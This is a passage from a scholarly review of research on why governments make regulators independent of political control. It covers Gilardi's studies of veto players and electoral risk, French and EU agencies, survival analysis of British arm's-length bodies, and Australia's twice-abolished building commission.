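The regression shows the same pattern across all seventeen countries. The coefficient on veto players is −0.063, so a regulator in the country with the most veto players would score about 0.20 less than a similar one in the country with the fewest. Gilardi first found this negative link in 2002, among 33 regulators in seven countries. He concluded that veto players and independent regulators are substitutes, because both protect policies from change. Where several parties must agree to change a policy, it is fairly safe without an independent agency, whereas a British minister has to create one to get that protection.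 Studies of central banks have mostly found the opposite, and Gilardi could not explain why.

The coefficient would also be negative if British governments granted independence freely because they knew they could take it back. Gilardi's data cannot rule this out, since they cover only the independence agencies have in law and do not follow the agencies through a change of government.

The coefficient on veto players is also less secure than the one on replacement risk. The three measures of veto players are meant to capture nearly the same thing, but the correlations between them are 0.24, 0.36 and 0.76. Two of them gave a clear negative link with independence, and the third gave a link too weak to distinguish from zero. With their revised index, Hanretty and Koop found a coefficient of −0.07, close to Gilardi's. Guardiancich and Guidi, who also took account of how far employers and unions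 coordinate wage bargaining, found a small positive coefficient that was not statistically significant.

None of these analyses found a clear tendency for countries with more veto players to have more independent regulators, which the Westminster argument requires. It is still uncertain whether countries with fewer veto players have more independent ones. Ireland is an imperfect example of a Westminster system because coalitions have often governed it, so Britain is the only country in the data that fits the label well.

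Gilardi took his evidence about motives from Vogel's account of how Thatcher's officials approached telecommunications. The officials wanted a regulator that Labour could not easily capture, and they also believed on principle that regulation should be separate from policy.

Ministers had good reason to expect Labour's return, since power had passed between the two parties four times between 1964 and 1979. But the Conservatives, who created Oftel in 1984, stayed in office until 1997, so for its first thirteen years Oftel constrained only the party that had founded it. Nobody in 1984 could have known how long they would govern, so this does not show that they misjudged the risk. It does show how much a government can constrain itself by guarding against a defeat that comes late. The account covers only one industry in one country, and it is the only direct evidence of motive in the 2005 article.

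### When governments created their regulators

A country's average risk over forty years is a poor measure of the risk ministers faced in the year they acted. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, addressed this by studying when governments created each agency. The data set covers 119 regulators in the same seventeen countries and seven sectors, from roughly 1950 to 2002. The statistical models use 117 combinations of country and sector, in which governments created 77 agencies.

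He used event history analysis to estimate how likely a government was to create an independent regulator in a given sector in a given year, with 4,405 observations across countries, sectors and years. This let him use the actual replacement risk in each year. He used the country's average risk over the whole period to represent a party's chances of returning to office, for the same reason as before. He also included a measure of political constraints, meaning how hard the political system makes it to change policy, and controlled for market reforms, European directives and the number of agencies that already existed.

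Higher replacement risk made governments more likely to create a regulator. The effect was weaker in countries with high average risk, where a defeated party could expect to return soon. It was also weaker where political constraints were strong. All three results were statistically significant in every version of the model he reported. The table gives his predicted chance that a government would create a regulator in 1995, with the other variables held constant.

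| Situation of the government | Few political constraints | Many political constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of replacement, poor chance of returning | 1% | 2% |
| Low risk of replacement, good chance of returning | 3% | 4% |
| High risk of replacement, poor chance of returning | 7% | 4% |
| High risk of replacement, good chance of returning | 6% | 3% |

Gilardi warned that only the comparisons between these figures mean anything, because their absolute size depends on where he set the other variables.

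The column for few constraints is the relevant one for Westminster systems. With few constraints, a government with a poor chance of returning to office was seven times as likely to create a regulator when its risk of replacement was high as when it was low. With many constraints, the same increase in risk only doubled the chance. Moe and Caldwell would expect the reverse. This is better evidence against their view than the country averages, since it concerns governments that were at risk when they acted.

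The evidence that governments worry about binding themselves is weaker. When risk was high and constraints were few, governments with a poor chance of returning were slightly more likely to create a regulator than those with a good chance, at 7% against 6%. When risk was low, the order was reversed, at 1% against 3%. Gilardi called the picture somewhat ambiguous. If parties that expected to return soon did hesitate to create regulators, the effect was small.

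Gilardi brought this work together in his book *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (Gilardi 2008). He still concluded that governments delegate partly to constrain their successors, and that they have less need to do so in political systems where policy is hard to change. He also gave a large role to imitation, as governments copied an arrangement that had become normal elsewhere.

### What the two studies could not measure

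The first study covers 106 regulators but has only seventeen values each for replacement risk and veto players, because all regulators in a country share the same values. Gilardi adjusted his margins of error to allow for this, but the study still compares only seventeen countries. Anything else that high-risk countries have in common, such as a legal tradition or a way of organising business, could be mistaken for an effect of alternation.

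Regulators' independence also often varies considerably within a country. Gilardi and Maggetti found that scores were fairly similar across sectors in Britain, France and Norway but differed widely in Austria, Italy and Portugal. Governments in those last three countries made very different choices across sectors despite facing the same electoral risk.

The averages also fit poorly with the timing of the decisions they are supposed to explain. Governments created most of these agencies from the mid-1980s onwards, but the averages cover 1960 to 2000. Britain's figure therefore includes the changes of government in the 1960s as well as the 1997 election, which ministers in the 1980s could not have foreseen. The retest by Guardiancich and Guidi used only the years from 1990 to 2002, which are closer to many of the decisions, and still found the positive link.

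Independence scores raise a similar problem because they describe the law in 2001 to 2003. By then, governments had rewritten the rules of most of the older agencies, usually to make them more independent, so the government that created an agency is often not the one that wrote the rules Gilardi scored. The study of timing avoids this problem but records only whether an agency was created, so weak and strong agencies count equally. Neither study compares how independent a government made a regulator with how likely that government was to lose office at the time. That comparison would test the theory most directly, but it would require the original text of each founding law.

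Both studies also cover only formal rules. Gilardi thought that independence in practice was probably more important, but he had no measure of it. He also did not follow the agencies after their creation. Because Europe's privatisations had come after an earlier wave of nationalisation, he thought it would be bold to claim that independent regulators were there to stay.

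## Other explanations for the European pattern

A government that fears its successor has as much reason to insulate a central bank from political control as it does an energy regulator. Parties often disagree about interest rates, and a new finance minister who controls them can reverse the old policy in a day. Theorists of central banking such as Alex Cukierman and Susanne Lohmann therefore predicted that governments would make central banks independent when they expected to lose office.

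*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) compares regulators and central banks in the seventeen countries of Gilardi's earlier study. Regulators again had more independence where replacement risk was high and veto players were few, but the opposite was true of central banks. A general fear of successors cannot explain both patterns.

### Regulators and central banks compared

Gilardi now measured veto players only by Tsebelis's count, which is 1 for Britain and 3.87 for Switzerland. His estimates imply that, in a country with average replacement risk, a utility regulator would have an independence score of about 0.70 with Britain's count and about 0.44 with Switzerland's. He modelled the effect of replacement risk only as a straight line, so the article does not show whether independence falls where power changes hands most often.

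He scored central banks on two published measures of legal independence. Both gave the reversed pattern, with central banks most independent where replacement risk was low, for the period before the Maastricht Treaty, which required countries that wanted to join the euro to make their central banks more independent. (One sentence in his results states the opposite, but his introduction and conclusion both report this pattern.) France fits the theory badly, because it has the highest replacement risk in the data, yet its central bank got an independent monetary policy committee only in 1994, after the treaty.

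Gilardi's data did not support an alternative grouping in which central banks and utility regulators follow one pattern and other regulators follow another. He considered this grouping because central banks and utility regulators both have to reassure people who make long-term financial decisions. But regulators outside the utilities still showed the original pattern. When he pooled central banks with utility regulators, the effects of replacement risk and veto players disappeared, and they reappeared with opposite signs once he let them differ between the two groups.

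The comparison covers at most seventeen central banks and has the same timing problem as his earlier study, because it again averages replacement risk over 1960 to 2000. One of the central bank measures describes the law in 1990, so a quarter of the averaging period came later, and Germany's Bundesbank dates from 1957, before the period began. The central bank result is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

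### Are checks on government a precondition or a substitute?

Researchers on central banks mostly think delegation is believable only where there are veto players. A government may promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election to create jobs. Workers and firms who expect this will raise wages and prices in advance, so the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Handing interest rates to an independent bank solves the problem only if veto players make it hard for the government to take them back. Peter Moser, Philip Keefer and David Stasavage all made versions of this argument, and Moe and Caldwell's point about repeal in Westminster systems has the same logic.

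Gilardi reviews the tests that support this explanation. Moser found that central banks had more legal independence in countries with strong checks and balances. Keefer and Stasavage found that greater independence lowered inflation only where checks were relatively strong. This is better evidence because it concerns the effects of independence, not just its legal form. Lohmann found that the Bundesbank was more sensitive to political pressure when the veto players had similar aims and so could more easily have agreed to change its law. If she is right, a government can influence an independent body because it could repeal that body's independence, even if it never does.

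Researchers on regulation usually treat veto players as a substitute for delegation, as Gilardi did in his earlier work. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller argued that investors in utilities can trust a government's promises more when the political system limits what ministers and parliament can do. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument about England, where reforms after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 added veto players and made the Crown's commitments easier to believe.

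Most tests of this reading come from Gilardi's own work. He found that opening up a utility market made governments more likely to create a regulator, but only in countries with few veto players. Jacint Jordana and David Levi-Faur found the reverse in Latin America, where countries with many veto players were more likely to set up independent regulators. The substitute reading may therefore describe Western Europe better than parliamentary or presidential government in general.

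The two readings are less opposed than they look. Gilardi points out that if veto players make delegation hard to reverse, they should make other decisions hard to reverse too. Delegation then helps only to the extent that the agency lasts longer than the policy would have without it. More veto players make both last longer, and the gap between them can widen or narrow.

One possible explanation, which Gilardi does not discuss, is that some policies can be changed only by a new law, while others need only a minister's decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent agency has a 50% chance of surviving a change of government where there are few veto players and a 90% chance where there are many.

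| How a government changes the policy | Veto players | Chance it lasts without an agency | Chance it lasts with one | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Few | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| New law | Many | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Minister's decision | Few | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Minister's decision | Many | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

When a finance minister can change interest rates alone, veto players can protect monetary policy only by blocking laws that would weaken the central bank, so they make delegation more useful. Where a policy is already set by statute, veto players can block changes to it directly, and an agency adds less protection. This explanation is incomplete, because energy ministers can often change prices without a new law too. By this reasoning, utility regulators should resemble central banks, but Gilardi found that they do not.

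Mark Hallerberg explained central bank independence without relying on credibility. He argued that federalism and the number of parties in government affect how far politicians can control the economy and whether voters can hold them responsible for it. In his account, those conditions shape how much independence politicians want the central bank to have. Because the argument depends on features of monetary and budget policy, it does not apply to regulators of telephones or medicines. If he is right, we can learn little about regulators from the central bank pattern.

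Culture is another possible explanation. Countries that remember high inflation, Germany above all, may want an independent central bank whatever their constitution, and some may happen to have many veto players. Gilardi offered both ideas as speculation. As they stand, neither explains why replacement risk also has the opposite effect on central banks.

### Thirty-three French authorities

Comparing agencies within one country removes differences in legal tradition and constitution. *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?* (Elgie and McMenamin, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2005) makes this comparison for France. It covers 33 of the 34 independent administrative authorities listed by the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ranging from the telecoms regulator to the Children's Ombudsman. It omits one that dated from the wartime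 Vichy regime.

Half of each authority's independence score came from how its head and board got and kept their posts. The other half came from its powers, such as whether it could investigate, license or punish. The broadcasting and telecoms regulators scored highest, at 0.87, and the Cinema Ombudsman lowest, at 0.17.

Unlike Gilardi's averages, their measure of political uncertainty refers to the date when each authority was created. It adds together three things:

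- how soon the next presidential or parliamentary election had to take place;
- how many such elections France had held per year over the previous ten years;
- how often those elections had moved power between left and right.

They also counted the veto players in the government of the day. Neither political uncertainty nor the number of veto players had a detectable effect on independence. Authorities were more independent if they regulated a market that the state had opened to competition. By their estimate, regulating such a market would raise an authority's score from 0.40 to about 0.64. Authorities whose boards reserved more seats for experts were also somewhat more independent, though this result was less certain.

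This is the most direct challenge to the theory so far, since the study measured uncertainty at the right moment. But the estimate is very imprecise. If an authority scores 0.50 at the lowest level of uncertainty in the French data, the margin of error allows a score anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.71 at the highest level. The upper end would be a rise of about 0.21, as large as the gain Gilardi found between the most stable country in Europe and the average one.

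The uncertainty scores are also in doubt. Elgie and McMenamin calculate a score of 0.77 for the telecoms regulator in a worked example, but their data table gives it 0.12. The table gives the broadcasting regulator the same score, although that regulator dates from a government that held office between 1988 and 1991 and the telecoms regulator dates from July 1996. If the regression used the figures in the table, it may not have tested the measure they describe.

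Two features of the design also weaken the test. The independence scores come from the laws in force at the end of 2001, so they include any changes other governments made after an agency was created. The measure of past changes of power counts none before 1981, so it treats ministers in the late 1970s as safe even if they expected to lose. Hanretty and Koop's criticism that Gilardi's index mixes power with independence applies more strongly here, because powers make up half the independence score. Market regulators need powers to license and punish, which may partly explain their higher scores.

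Elgie and McMenamin suggest that governments' fear of what their successors will do matters only for bodies that voters notice. They counted the words per month in *Le Monde* articles that named an authority in the headline. The broadcasting regulator averaged 209 and the data protection commission 46, while the other 31 averaged 4.4. Ministers plausibly did not worry about what the next government would do to the Central Rating Office. But with only two prominent authorities, Elgie and McMenamin could not test the idea. The telecoms regulator also had as much independence as the broadcasting regulator, despite averaging only 9 words a month.

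### Twenty-nine EU agencies

The European Union (EU) has its own agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency. Member governments help write the agencies' founding laws, and a government can lose control of an EU policy without losing an election, because the others may outvote it. Wonka and Rittberger (2009), in *How Independent are EU Agencies?*, adapted Gilardi's index to score 29 of these agencies. Their index gives equal weight to the agency's mandate, its head, its board, and its rules for internal organisation and decisions.

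In a 2010 article, they used the scores to ask why some agencies were more independent than others. Their main explanation was political uncertainty, according to Ruffing and Weinrich's *Mapping the European administrative space*. Until 2009 the EU divided its work into three pillars. In the first, which included the single market, governments worried about being outvoted, so they gave agencies more independence to protect the policies they had agreed. In the other two, which dealt with foreign policy, security and policing, each government could veto decisions, so there was less need for independent agencies.

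This finding supports the substitute reading, because a veto protects policy as insulation otherwise would. The measure of uncertainty also dates from fairly close to when the agency was designed, because the voting rule belongs to the policy field in which governments set up the agency. The independence scores are less well timed, because they include every amendment up to December 2008.

The comparison is uneven, with 23 agencies in the first pillar and three in each of the others. Those six also work on security, where governments may want close control whatever the voting rule. The index is also a problem because one item on the agency's mandate makes up a quarter of the score. Ruffing and Weinrich replaced that item in their own version to separate independence from power. Earlier research they review found that EU agencies with greater powers started out with less independence. The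 study supports the general idea of protecting policy from rivals, but it does not test alternation in government, because being outvoted in Brussels is a different risk from losing office at home.

Wonka and Rittberger have since offered a different explanation, with Ruffing and other colleagues. In *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (2024), they argue that an agency's tasks strongly shape its design. Politicians want an agency that is competent but that they can also control, and how they balance the two depends on whether it regulates, authorises products, carries out policy or supplies information. The paper scores the independence of an agency's leaders separately from its freedom to run its own work. The European Medicines Agency and the EU's cybersecurity centre have the same overall independence, but politicians control the first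 mainly through its people and the second mainly through its decisions, a difference that a single score of the kind Gilardi used would not show.

### Regulators that European law required

Some governments created regulators because European law obliged them to. In competition policy, a 2003 EU regulation required every member state to assign enforcement to a competition authority or the courts. Guidi, in *Delegation and Varieties of Capitalism*, notes that it did not require the authority to be independent, and governments made very different choices. Members of Italy's authority serve seven years and nobody can remove them. The president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office has no fixed term, and the office sits under the economics ministry.

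European obligations can therefore explain why an authority exists without explaining how well the law protects it. The Maastricht Treaty, however, specified that central banks must be independent. After that, differences in domestic politics no longer explained much of the variation among them.

A 2003 EU directive required member states to designate an electricity regulator independent of the industry. In 2005, Germany moved electricity regulation from a ministry to a federal network agency. This could have happened without any change in Germany's replacement risk.

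A European obligation to create regulators that applied equally to every country could not by itself produce a link between regulators' independence and replacement risk. But exposure to European law may have varied along with domestic politics. Switzerland has the most veto players in the data. The same four parties shared its government in the same proportions from 1959 to 2003, and it had no duty to follow EU directives. Austria, which has the lowest replacement risk, joined the EU only in 1995. Regulators in both countries have little independence, and a comparison of seventeen countries cannot easily show whether that is because governments felt safe, because vetoes protected their policies, or because the EU had put less pressure on them.

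Gilardi's study of when governments created regulators accounts for this problem better because it controlled for European directives. But it cannot show whether governments at greater risk of losing office gave their regulators more independence than European law required.

Guidi offers an economic explanation for why some competition authorities are more independent than others. He found the most independent ones in countries where a moderate share of employees work for firms that belong to employers' associations. He reasons that countries with very free or very coordinated markets already reassure investors, while mixed economies have more to gain from an independent authority. He also included a measure of how far governments had varied between left and right, but it covers the whole period from 1990 to 2008, so it does not show the political conditions ministers faced when they founded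 each authority.

### Regulators that governments copied

A government may also create a regulator because its neighbours have one. Ministers may believe that the model works or want to look modern, and officials who meet their foreign counterparts bring back the same model. The government then adopts independence as part of the model, whether or not it expects to lose office.

Gilardi treated influence between countries as a cause separate from domestic politics and European pressure. He tested it by counting the regulators that already existed, assuming that a government is more likely to follow a common practice than a rare one. But this count rises over time, as does anything else that was spreading through Europe in the same years, such as privatisation or a change in economic ideas. A strong effect of the count suggests that governments influenced one another, but it does not rule out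 that they were all responding to the same events.

In their study of France, Elgie and McMenamin mention that countries may converge on the same institutions, but they did not test for imitation because other motives were easier to measure. Some of what they attribute to market opening could therefore be imitation, since regulators for newly opened markets were spreading fastest.

Copying and EU rules are weaker explanations for Britain's early regulators. Oftel began work in 1984, before most other European regulators and well before the EU's 2003 rules on competition and electricity. Ministers could still have copied the United States, which had used independent commissions for decades. But in Vogel's account of the telecoms case, officials worried about a future Labour government when they were under the least outside pressure to create a regulator. Fear of a successor is therefore a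 more convincing motive for the countries that created regulators first than for those that followed in the 1990s.

### Newer tests and evidence from outside Europe

De Figueiredo tested the theory in the United States, where he could observe politicians' prospects when they acted. According to Gilardi, he studied the line-item veto, which lets a state governor strike out single items of spending, and found that conservative legislators proposed it only when they thought their electoral prospects were weak. This fits the theory closely, but the veto is a budget rule rather than an agency, and the states all have separately elected governors, unlike parliamentary democracies.

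Moschella and Pinto (2021) studied 53 countries, far more than any of the European studies. They asked whether governments gave the job of protecting the financial system as a whole to the central bank or to a committee of several regulators. Governments chose a single agency when political uncertainty was high and the agency had little independence. Moschella and Pinto conclude that politicians wanted to keep control of a policy that creates winners and losers.

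The governments facing uncertainty picked a body they could influence, which is close to the opposite of what Moe would predict. The study explains which body got the job, not how much protection the law gave it, so it does not refute him. A government might also prefer a pliable agency for its remaining time in office and give less thought to what its successor will do with it.

Neither this study nor the 2024 work on EU agencies tests Gilardi's result that alternation makes national regulators more independent. The evidence for that link still comes mainly from laws that researchers scored in the early 2000s.

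A better test is now possible at the European level. Ruffing, Weinrich and colleagues (2024), in *The European administrative space over time*, coded 206 regulations and amendments covering all 39 EU agencies from 1975 to 2022. Researchers can use such data to compare an agency's independence at its founding with the politics at the time, and then see who changed the rules later.

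## Whether new governments abolish their predecessors' agencies

Moe and Caldwell assume that new Westminster governments will often undo the agencies they inherit. Researchers have tested this assumption by listing the agencies that existed over a period, recording when each ended, and checking whether agencies ended sooner under governments that disagreed with the agencies' founders.

### Measuring an agency's risk of ending

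Some agencies still exist when a study ends, so nobody knows how long they will last. Leaving them out would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis avoids this problem by estimating the hazard, which is the risk that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

A hazard ratio compares the risks that two groups face. A ratio of 1 means the risks are equal, 0.5 means one group's risk is half the other's, and 1.2 means it is 20% higher. Small yearly differences add up. Suppose 10% of consumer councils end each year and regulators have a hazard ratio of 0.5 relative to them, so 5% of regulators end each year. After ten years, about 35 of every 100 councils and 60 of every 100 regulators would remain.

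### British agencies from 1985 to 2008

Greasley and Hanretty (2014) applied this method to Britain in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*. They followed 723 arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. These ranged from regulators such as Ofgem to small panels of advisers, and 420 of them ended during the study. Counting each year of each body's life as one observation gave 5,713 agency-years.

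Britain had no official list of abolished bodies, so Greasley and Hanretty searched the government's annual directories and treated a body as ended if it was missing from two editions in a row. They then checked these cases against parliamentary debates and newspapers. They counted mergers and replacements as endings because a body builds up its own reputation for independence and a successor has to start again. For example, they recorded the Independent Television Commission as ended even though Ofcom took over its television licensing in 2003.

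The two researchers also sorted the bodies by main purpose. Some regulate, some make decisions that ministers want the public to see as fair (such as awarding arts grants), some give expert advice, and some represent groups such as consumers. The researchers chose the same category for 76% of the bodies before discussing the rest, so the categories are approximate.

The study measured political disagreement with a published left-right scale that scores each year's government by the language of its budget speech. The distance between an agency's founders and the current government is the gap between their two scores. The table shows the main results, and its last two rows give the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, which is about 10 points on the scale for a government's position and 8.5 points for distance.

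| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators against representative bodies | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Bodies that make impartial decisions against representative bodies | 0.73 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
| Expert bodies against representative bodies | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Non-ministerial departments and executive bodies against advisory panels | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| A government further to the right | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |
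| A government further from the agency's founders | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |

The intervals, calculated from the study's coefficients, show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The published table gives a different interval for each ratio, such as 0.10 to 0.91 for regulators. The published intervals seem to come from adding the coefficient's margin of error directly to the ratio, which is a mistake because the two are on different scales.

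Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of abolition that representative bodies did. A body's legal form mattered about as much as its purpose. Ofgem, for example, is a non-ministerial department, a government department run by a board instead of a minister. Together, the effects of purpose and legal form imply that a regulator of this kind faces about 27% of the risk of an advisory panel that represents consumers. Greasley and Hanretty had no reliable data on staff or budgets, so part of the effect of legal form may reflect the difficulty and cost of closing a large organisation.

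These figures give a rough value for s, the chance that a regulator survives a new majority. Across all the bodies, 7.4% ended each year. Given the mix of purposes in the data, the ratios imply a yearly risk of about 10% for representative bodies and 5% for regulators. At 5% a year, about 77% of regulators would survive a five-year parliament, which is above both break-even points (50% and about 29%) in the worked example of a legal shield. The 77% is approximate because it ignores every difference between the bodies except their purpose. It also counts a regulator as surviving if a new government keeps it open but takes away its powers.

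Greasley and Hanretty expected hostile governments to close regulators much more often than friendly ones, in which case the 77% would mean little. They found almost no difference, with a risk ratio of 1.001 for each standard deviation of distance between a government and the regulator's founders. The result is firm for governments at a moderate distance, since the interval allows at most a 12% rise in risk per standard deviation. It is less firm at the extremes. For the two governments furthest apart on the scale, the same interval allows anything from a 44% fall in risk to an 81% rise.

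*Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary 2015) cites an estimate by Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis that an American agency's risk of termination rises by 60% when a party other than the one that founded it controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The British results are consistent with an effect that large only for governments at least 34 points apart, on a scale where the whole range was 43 points. Every British government between 1945 and 2010 would have counted as united in the American sense, so British agencies faced this danger far more often, apparently with less harm.

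The British test is seriously limited because power passed between the parties only once in those years, in 1997. Much of the variation in distance came from changes of position while one party stayed in office. Blair's government also had less to undo than an earlier Labour government might have had, since Labour had stopped opposing much of Thatcher's programme. Greasley and Hanretty warn against applying their results to a period with closer elections or coalitions.

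A broad definition of termination could hide an effect of party politics. In 2003 ministers closed the Apple and Pear Research Council, which growers paid for, and moved its work to a larger horticultural body. The industry had shrunk and a review had criticised the council. Party politics had little to do with the closure, but under such a definition it counts the same as an abolition by a hostile government.

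Agencies were more likely to end under right-wing governments, whoever had founded them. Greasley and Hanretty think that such governments abolish agencies partly to show their supporters that they are cutting the state. The effect shrank as public debt rose, and their figures imply that left-wing governments ended more agencies once debt passed about 43% of national income. A left-wing government that expects to lose to the right therefore has some reason to worry about its agencies, but so does a right-wing government that expects re-election.

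### Why a change of party might not matter

One of Greasley and Hanretty's three explanations is that British governments do not design agencies to favour their own side, so a successor has little to undo. The history of the Independent Television Commission supports this. Thatcher's government created it to license commercial broadcasters, and in its first year it took a licence away from an existing company. Thatcher wrote to the company's chairman that she was "heartbroken" and added, "I am only too painfully aware that I was responsible for the legislation." The commission had constrained the government that created it, and Labour had no partisan bias to remove.

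This explanation undermines the prediction about repeal and also the idea that governments create agencies to constrain their successors, since a government with that aim would probably try to build its preferences into the agency. It conflicts with Vogel's account of telecommunications, although Conservative ministers may have wanted to make the regulator hard for Labour to capture without stacking it in their own favour.

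Another explanation is a truce between parties, as in de Figueiredo's model. A party that expects to win most elections should break such a truce. Labour won by a landslide in 1997 and could expect more than one term, yet it kept most of the agencies it inherited. This is some evidence against a truce, although Labour could not have been sure that it would govern for thirteen years.

The last explanation is that agencies adjust to new ministers, who then have no need to abolish them. Greasley and Hanretty cite earlier work by Anthony Bertelli on how governments change what agencies must report. If they are right, a high survival rate is weak evidence that insulation works, since a regulator may survive because it complies with ministers. They think agencies comply only partly, because if ministers fully controlled them, abolition would serve no policy purpose and governments would have less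 reason to abolish as many as they do.

The survival data cannot show which explanation is right, and individual cases often have several causes. The Conservatives set up a lottery regulator, Oflot, under a 1993 Act. A parliamentary committee criticised its director-general, who resigned in 1998 after a libel case between two companies that had competed for the lottery licence. Labour, which had a new majority and favoured a non-profit operator at the time, announced two months later that a new commission would replace Oflot. But Oflot had failed badly enough that a Conservative government might also have replaced it.

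### Ministers and executive agencies

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examined British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These are a different kind of body from independent regulators. It found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had set up, to make their mark, and that heavy media attention strengthened this tendency. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be ended, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money from the government's budget had some protection.

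The conflict with Greasley and Hanretty most likely arises because executive agencies have much weaker legal protection than regulators. Executive agencies originated in a report to Thatcher that appeared in early 1988. According to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?*, it recommended that agencies carry out the government's executive work, such as issuing driving licences, within a framework of policy and resources set from above. Matthew Gill, a specialist on public bodies, told a House of Commons committee that an executive agency is part of a ministry, though institutionally separate, whereas a non-departmental public body has its own legal personality. Ministers can usually close or reorganise an executive agency without passing a law.

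Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies because governments create them for efficiency rather than to keep ministers at a distance. Investors may notice if ministers abolish an energy regulator, but few would change their plans because a driving licence agency was renamed. The sample therefore consists mostly of bodies that a government had a reason to leave alone.

Greasley and Hanretty measured how far a government's position was from that of the agency's founders. James and colleagues also looked at changes of prime minister and departmental minister, which often happen when the same party stays in office. A minister who wants credit for a reorganisation gains as much from closing a party colleague's agency as from closing an opponent's. James and colleagues also covered the years up to 2012, including the change of government in 2010 and the mass closures that followed.

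There is less evidence from other parliamentary countries, but it tends to support James and colleagues. Greasley and Hanretty mention a study of Lithuania, where a complete change of coalition brought more reorganisation, including closures, than a partial change. Researchers studying Norway have linked the rates at which agencies began and ended to different periods of party government. Most of this research describes patterns without testing other explanations for them.

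### The review of 2010 and the Food Standards Agency

British politicians of both main parties attack "quangos", a hostile name for arm's-length bodies, when in opposition. Dommett, MacCarthaigh and Hardiman, in *Reforming the Westminster Model of Agency Governance*, quote Thatcher in 1978 on "the croak of the quango" and Blair in 1996 promising to consign the quango state to history. Reviews under both parties reduced the number of bodies, but agencies remained a large part of the state.

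The biggest review covered 901 public bodies and came after the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition in 2010. The government planned for 192 to stop being public bodies, 118 to merge into 57, and 171 to be reformed. Labour had created 394 of the 901 since 1997, so if new governments target their rivals' agencies, the pattern should appear in this review.

O'Leary tested whether the founding party predicted which bodies the government planned to keep, using the 618 bodies with enough information. Bodies created by Conservative governments were no more likely to survive than those created by Labour governments. The strongest predictor was being an advisory panel, which made a body nearly five times less likely to survive. O'Leary thinks ministers chose these panels because they were easy to close and had few defenders.

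The result on party is less reassuring than it looks. Older bodies were somewhat more likely to survive, and O'Leary controlled for age. But nearly every young body in 2010 dated from the Labour governments of the previous thirteen years, so it would be difficult to distinguish a preference for older bodies from a dislike of Labour's. Some of Labour's bodies had also taken over the work of Conservative ones, so which party founded them depends partly on how they are classified.

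The review left out several of the most relevant bodies, including the Food Standards Agency, the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England. O'Leary's data also record what ministers planned rather than what happened. By January 2012, 56 of the 192 bodies marked for closure had shut, and the legislation behind many of the changes had been delayed and amended in Parliament.

Ministers said that a body could survive if it did precise technical work, had to make impartial decisions, or had to establish facts without political interference. A parliamentary committee found that they had applied these tests inconsistently. The UK Government replied that elected politicians should be accountable for state functions unless there was a compelling reason for independence. It was therefore turning some bodies into executive agencies under a minister, including the Child Maintenance and Enforcement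 Commission, which Labour had created in 2008. If James and colleagues are right, this change also makes a body easier for the next minister to end.

Saving money was a weaker justification. Nearly two-thirds of the bodies marked for closure had no separate budget, and the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, put the cost of carrying out the programme at more than £830 million, about double the original estimate. A former civil servant, writing in the Institute for Government's *The fate of quangos*, thought the programme rearranged the state more than it shrank it.

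The Food Standards Agency was outside the review but was nearly abolished. Blair had called for an independent food agency before the 1997 election, after a decade of food scares had damaged trust in the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. The agency opened in 2000 and soon showed some independence by declining to support ministers' claims that organic food was healthier. Newspapers reported in July 2010 that the new health secretary would abolish it.

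The coalition kept the agency but moved its responsibilities for food labelling and authenticity back to ministries. The agency had taken positions on labelling that food retailers disliked. Greasley and Hanretty think the government's need for credibility saved the agency. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

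This episode shows how survival studies can overstate protection. Greasley and Hanretty's data stop in 2008, but the Food Standards Agency would have counted as a survivor even in later data. A food company that wanted weaker labelling rules would have cared much more about labelling moving to a ministry than about the agency staying open. The 77% estimate for a five-year parliament is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often a regulator keeps the powers its founders gave it.

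### An Australian commission abolished twice

Australia provides a clear example of the behaviour Moe and Caldwell expected. The Australian Building and Construction Commission investigated unlawful strikes and coercion in the building industry and took unions and employers to court. The conservative Liberal–National coalition supported it, while the Labor Party, which trade unions founded and still help to fund, opposed it.

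| Date | Government | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2005 | Coalition, under John Howard | The commission opens |
| 1 June 2012 | Labor, under Julia Gillard | An inspectorate with weaker powers replaces it |
| 2 December 2016 | Coalition, under Malcolm Turnbull | The commission returns |
| 6 February 2023 | Labor, under Anthony Albanese | The commission closes and the general workplace regulator takes over |

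Each party reversed the other's decision, so neither version of the commission lasted seven years. Under Greasley and Hanretty's broad definition, the inspectorate would also count as ended, making three endings in under eleven years.

The first commission still constrained the Coalition's opponents for a while. Labor took office in December 2007 and needed four and a half years to replace it. The Coalition won power in September 2013 and took more than three years to bring it back, largely because the upper house rejected the bills. After Labor won the May 2022 election, its workplace minister cut back the commission's role by regulation within about two months, and the commission closed less than nine months after the election. A party that expected to lose office in 2007 would still have gained something from the commission.

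In de Figueiredo's model, a truce is possible only if the parties gain more in total from two surviving programmes than from one. Energy regulators can meet that condition, since both parties want reliable supplies and private investment. The building commission policed unions close to Labor, so much of the Coalition's gain from it was a loss to Labor, which helps to explain why no truce formed. A regulator that mainly restricts one party's allies probably faces a much higher risk of abolition than the British averages suggest, and that risk would be hard to detect in a survival study that pools hundreds of bodies.

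### Britain since 2024

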